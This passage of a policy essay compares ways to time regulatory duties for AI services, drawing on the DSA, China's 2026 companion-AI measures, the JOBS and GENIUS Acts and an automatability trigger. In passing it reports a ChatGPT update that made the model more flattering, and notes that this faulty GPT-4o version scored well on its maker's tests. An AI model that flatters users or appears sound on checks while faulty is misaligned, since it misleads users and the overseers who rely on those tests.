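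If the DSA's strictest duties began automatically four months after a company published a user figure above 45 million, OpenAI's duties would have started in February 2026, ten months earlier than they will, because it published such a figure on 21 October 2025. ChatGPT search would still have had about 150 million users by then, because OpenAI reports only every six months. If the law had counted single months instead of six-month averages, the four months would have started around early February 2025 and ended in early June, when the average was about 60 million.

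Because the duties applied only after designation, doubt about whether a chatbot is a search engine delayed them. An automatic rule would not have settled that question, but it would have required OpenAI to comply or defend its refusal in court.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a threshold that takes effect by itself. Under California's SB 53, a developer becomes subject to the fuller duties as soon as it meets the compute and revenue tests. Since February 2022, China has similarly required a service with more than a million users to undergo a security review before it lists its shares abroad, according to Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*. A company knows when it is planning to list, so it can hardly miss the trigger.

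A law can also have several thresholds, with more duties at each. A chatbot might have to report its user numbers from 1 million users, assess its risks from 10 million, and pay for audits from 45 million. Each threshold adds fewer duties than a single one would, so a company has less reason to stay below it.

Another design applies duties at launch and lifts them for products that stay small, so the company has to show that it is small. The DSA lets a company with few staff publish no user numbers, even if its audience is huge. Under this design, the company would gain nothing by withholding them.

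Finally, duties can start a fixed time after launch, such as 12 months, whatever the product's size. This avoids the need to count users, but the law must define "launch". For example, Google released Gmail by invitation in 2004, opened it to everyone in 2007 and kept the "beta" label until 2009.

### China's two assessments

China has combined a duty that applies at launch with a threshold that takes effect automatically. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued measures on 10 April 2026 on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. Companies had more than those three months to prepare, because the December 2025 draft already contained the same user thresholds,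 according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

China's measures cover AI companions and virtual partners but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess its service's safety and send a report to the provincial office of the regulator before launching the service or adding such a feature to an existing one. It must do both again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

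The monthly threshold is 1/450 of the EU's, in a country with about three times as many people. It also suits companion apps better, because they can have small, devoted audiences.

A provider's report must cover, among other things, how many people use the service, for how long, and how old they are. Hardly any of this information exists before launch, so the later assessment can use evidence that the earlier one could not. This partly answers the argument that an assessor has little to examine when a product has no users.

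A major technical change also requires a new assessment (Han Kun, 2026). Such a rule might have applied to the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but only if a change in a model's manner counted as major and ChatGPT counted as an emotional service.

Most of the other duties apply at any size. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, must remind people who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI, and must step in when someone appears to be at risk of suicide. Size therefore affects only when a provider must reassess its service.

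The early evidence from China is mostly about the start date. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would close their "agent" features on 15 July, the day the measures took effect, according to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). These features let people talk to characters with a set personality, including characters made by other users. Tencent had closed a similar feature in Yuanbao on 30 June, according to 冯奕然's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

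Doubao cited only a change to the product. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that the platforms could not check every user-made agent for features that created an emotional bond, so they closed the feature to be safe. Tian Feng, who runs a research institute, pointed to the user thresholds, which the big platforms easily exceeded, and to their liability for whatever users create.

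Zhang's explanation is more convincing, because the duties applied to new emotional features regardless of size. Either way, the companies removed more than the law required. The measures don't cover agents that look things up or draft documents, but many of these disappeared along with the companions, and some users wrote that they were heartbroken.

All three companies were far above both thresholds on the first day, so their reaction doesn't show whether the repeat assessment catches problems as a small app grows. The repeat assessment is the part of the Chinese rule most relevant to scale triggers.

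### Precedents in finance and company law

The US Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 temporarily relaxes some reporting duties for newly listed companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies" under Section 101. As passed, the Act covered companies with annual revenue below $1 billion, adjusted for inflation. They could go without an outside auditor's report on their internal financial controls, show investors two years of audited accounts instead of three, and disclose less about executives' pay.

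The relief ends automatically. A company loses it at the end of the financial year after the fifth anniversary of its first public share sale, or earlier if it exceeds the revenue limit, issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt in three years, or becomes a "large accelerated filer", broadly a company with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors. Because of the fixed time limit, a company knows the latest possible end date when it lists.

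*The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimated that the Act led to 21 more stock market listings a year, an increase of 25%. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) found no fall in accounting, legal or underwriting fees. It also found that companies covered by the Act sold their shares further below the first day's closing price, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for knowing less. The temporary relief brought more companies to the market, but their existing shareholders bore part of the cost. Users of a free chatbot are in a weaker position than these investors, because they can't get a lower price in return for knowing less.

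The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Once a state-supervised issuer has more than $10 billion of tokens in circulation, it must either move within 360 days to the federal framework, where state and federal regulators supervise it jointly, or stop issuing new tokens from the day it crosses the threshold until its total falls back below $10 billion. No official has to designate the issuer, though the federal regulator can grant a waiver that leaves it under state supervision alone. The Act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, so nobody has yet seen how issuers behave near the threshold.

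Giving AI companies a similar choice would directly limit overshoot. A chatbot company that crossed a user threshold could either meet the duties by a deadline or stop accepting new users until it did. A pause would hurt a company whose growth depends on momentum, which is why few would miss the deadline.

The EU's exemption for small enterprises ends more slowly. Article 19 of the DSA exempts small companies that run online platforms from most of the extra duties for platforms, and they keep the exemption for 12 months after they lose small-enterprise status. Under the EU's general definition of small enterprises, a company loses that status only after exceeding the limits for two financial years in a row. A start-up that outgrew the limits in 2026 and stayed above them would lose its status at the end of 2027 and have the extra duties from the end of 2028.

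Three years of relief would be far too long for a product that grows as fast as ChatGPT. Article 19 addresses this by ending the relief when the Commission designates the platform as very large. Although the relief applies automatically, ending it early requires a decision by the Commission.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

Lawmakers could also tie when a law takes effect to the cost of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger" in their Institute for Law & AI working paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Under this approach, some rules would take effect only once AI systems can do most of the compliance work. The two usually disagree about how much regulation AI needs, and they present the trigger as a compromise between regulating too early and too late.

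One example is a ban on exporting the weights (the learned numbers) of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this now requires human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The ban would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%, cost at most $10,000 per model, and be available to every company on fair terms. All these figures are placeholders.

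The trigger is not fully automatic, because an official has to make that determination. But one decision would start the duty for every company at once, whereas designation takes a separate decision for each service. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that their trigger caps the cost for everyone, while a size threshold spares small companies the cost without reducing it.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, think that companies cannot comply quickly enough by hand, but add that researchers have not yet specified how to automate the work. Paul and Nandy (2026) report an encouraging first test in *Governance-as-Code*. They turned the EU AI Act's high-risk duties into 43 automatic checks and ran them on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found and cut the labor from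 72 hours to 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours on review, so even instant software would have cut the labor by only about 80%. The test covered only two systems, and the researchers were testing their own framework.

If a comparable saving applied to the most expensive duty costed earlier, a quality system, its cost would fall from about $400,000 to around $100,000 per product. To justify imposing it at launch, the system would then have to prevent about $20 million of harm in each successful product, down from about $80 million. Cheaper compliance weakens the main reason for exempting small products. However, better software would not help with every duty, since it cannot shorten a six-month waiting period.

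The strongest objection is that the rule may come too late. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools that make the rule cheap to comply with. In their example, one person with a pathogen could do more damage than decades of compliance costs. In the recorded discussion *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), O'Keefe said the trigger makes most sense where no catastrophe is likely before the tools exist, which rules out some of the risks that worry him most.

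Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed the two, contrasted the idea with US rules on car emissions. Regulators have sometimes set an emissions standard before the technology to meet it existed, and left the industry to find a way by the deadline. Frazier replied with a compromise in which the rule would take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no tool had appeared. The rule could still start earlier if a tool appeared, but it could not be delayed indefinitely.

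Rozenshtein also asked why AI companies would build a tool that would trigger their own regulation. O'Keefe expects outsiders to build it on top of existing models, including open ones that nobody can withdraw. That is plausible for tools that handle paperwork, but a reliable test of whether a model helps with pathogens is much harder to build, and the companies best placed to build it may be the ones facing regulation.

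Companies might still learn to pass the software's checks without making their products safer. Frazier replied that they would have little reason to, since passing would bring no reward. But his own paper suggests that regulators might inspect companies less often if they use an approved tool, or presume that they comply. Such a presumption is a reward, and a faulty model can score well on its maker's tests, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

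### Three invented products

The differences between the four designs are easiest to see on products with different histories. Each of these starts in the EU in month 0, and the figures are monthly users:

- The sprinter has 25 million users in its first month and 50 million from the second month on.
- The fad grows just as fast and has 50 million in months 2 and 3, but then falls to 35 million, 20 million and, from month 6, 5 million.
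- The climber starts with 1 million and grows by 20% a month. It passes 45 million in month 21, since ln(45) ÷ ln(1.2) ≈ 20.9.

The designs also need specific numbers. Designation follows the DSA, with user numbers averaged over six months and reported every six months, two months for the decision, and a four-month grace period. Under the automatic threshold, duties start four months after the first month above 45 million users. The tiers are the ones suggested above, with reporting due at once and four months' grace for the assessment and the audits. Launch duties lapse after a year for any product with fewer than 10 million users. The fixed period is 12 months.

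| Design | Sprinter | Fad | Climber | Products that stay tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Month 12 to 17 | Never | Month 30 to 35 | No duties |
| Threshold that takes effect by itself | Month 6 | Month 6, with 5 million users left | Month 25 | No duties |
| Tiers | Reports in month 1, assessment in month 5, audits in month 6 | The same as the sprinter | Reports from launch, assessment in month 17, audits in month 25 | No duties |
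| Launch duties, lifted for small products | From launch | From launch to month 12 | From launch to month 12 | From launch to month 12 |
| Fixed time after launch | Month 12 | Month 12, with 5 million users | Month 12, with 9 million users | Month 12, if they still exist |

Designation works best for the fad, whose six-month average never rises above about 31 million. But it disadvantages the sprinter's users, because 50 million people use that product for at least ten months before the duties start. The climber would have 237 million users by month 30 if its growth held, though growth would probably have slowed by then.

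The automatic threshold cuts the delay for the sprinter to four months, but it makes the fad's owner pay for a full set of audits just as the audience leaves. Lawmakers could avoid most such mistakes by applying the duties only after a product has been above the threshold for three months in a row. The fad would then avoid the duties, and they would start two months later for the other two products.

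Tiers make much less difference for fast products than one might expect. The sprinter passes two of the three thresholds in its first month, so its audits start no earlier than they would under a single threshold. Tiers make more difference for the climber, which has to assess its risks at about 22 million users, four months before it reaches 45 million.

Only launch duties protect the sprinter's first users, but they put the same burden on every product that never grows. They also end too early for the climber, which has 8.9 million users after a year, just under the limit, and passes 45 million nine months later with no duties. A law of this kind needs a second threshold that brings the duties back.

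The fixed period gets the timing almost backwards, giving the sprinter a year without duties but imposing them on the climber nine months before it is large. Small products that survive the year must also comply. A fixed period works better as a limit on how long relief can last, as in the JOBS Act, than as the only trigger for duties.

A mixture does better on these three cases than any single design. Cheap duties, such as reporting user numbers and having a procedure for users in crisis, could start at launch, and three months in a row above 45 million users could trigger the expensive ones. The sprinter would have the cheap duties from the first day and the rest from month 8. The fad would never have to pay for an audit. The climber would already be large when its audits started in month 27, so it would help if steady growers began the four months of preparation when a forecast predicts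 that they will cross the threshold.

### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. The best evidence comes from France, where companies with 50 or more employees have had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and draw up a formal plan before larger layoffs. The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Using data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimate in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that these rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust slowly and 1.3% if they adjust freely.

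Gourio and Roys (2014) studied the same gap in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* and reached a much smaller figure. They treated most of the cost as a single payment when a firm first reaches 50 employees, about equal to one worker's yearly salary, and found that abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by less than 0.3%. The cluster of firms at 49 employees is clear, but the estimated loss of output depends heavily on the model. The cluster is also much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms report on their tax forms, which suggests that some of these firms report fewer employees than they have.

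Under a 2019 law, many French duties based on headcount start only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row, so a brief expansion doesn't trigger them. The same rule for AI would exempt a chatbot from the strictest duties for five years after it crossed the threshold.

An AI company would find it harder to stay just below a user threshold than a French firm would to stay below 50 employees. The firm can choose not to hire a fiftieth worker, but a company holding a popular chatbot at 44 million users would have to turn people away and lose them to a rival. Compute is more like headcount, because a developer chooses it in advance. A training run that stopped just short of 10^26 operations would avoid SB 53 altogether and give up very little capability. Clustering just below the threshold is therefore a bigger risk for triggers based on inputs, such as compute or headcount,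 than for those based on user counts.

### Splitting, disputed counts and weak enforcement

A company can also stay below a threshold by splitting its product. Two apps with 30 million users each would both fall below a 45 million threshold, even if they ran on the same model and did nearly the same thing. Some leading Chinese platforms have already moved their agents to separate apps, according to 冯奕然. Tian considers this good practice because a separate app can have its own moderation and limits for minors, and he expects it to become standard. It would also give each app its own user count. A successful companion app would soon cross China's low thresholds anyway, but with a threshold of 45 million, splitting the product could delay the duties for years. Adding up the users of similar services within one corporate group, as SB 53 does with revenue, would prevent most of this avoidance.

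Disputes over user numbers matter more when no regulator decides, as with California's short-lived million-user threshold, which each company applied to itself. For fast-growing products, counting errors delay the rules only slightly. A company that undercounts its users by a tenth and doubles every 80 days crosses the threshold about 12 days late. But if a product has stopped growing close to the threshold, as Roblox nearly has, the same error could keep it outside the rules permanently. The presumption in the EU's Digital Markets Act partly addresses this, since the company has to argue against it. An automatic rule could go further by keeping the duties in force during the dispute.

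The most serious weakness of automatic duties is that a company may ignore them. With designation, the regulator at least knows which companies to watch. In China, a reporter who returned to the companion app 喵呜小手机 after 15 July found that it had added identity checks but still offered many sexualized characters, along with some presented as 16-year-old girls. The fine for serious violations, or for refusing to correct them, is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and the maximum is about $30,000 even when people are harmed. For a popular app, that is roughly the price of a few risk assessments. The power to order a service to close is a much stronger threat.

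China also uses app stores to enforce the rules. A store must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it, and may have to remove an app that breaks the rules, so the regulator doesn't have to find each new app itself. The companion app EchoMe shows how much a missing listing can matter. After a newspaper investigation in spring 2026, and before the measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou pressed the company to withdraw the app and fix it, and it was still missing from the stores on 21 July. App stores cannot check chatbots that people use through a web browser, so those would need another checkpoint, such as the payment providers that Shultz and colleagues proposed for nudification sites.
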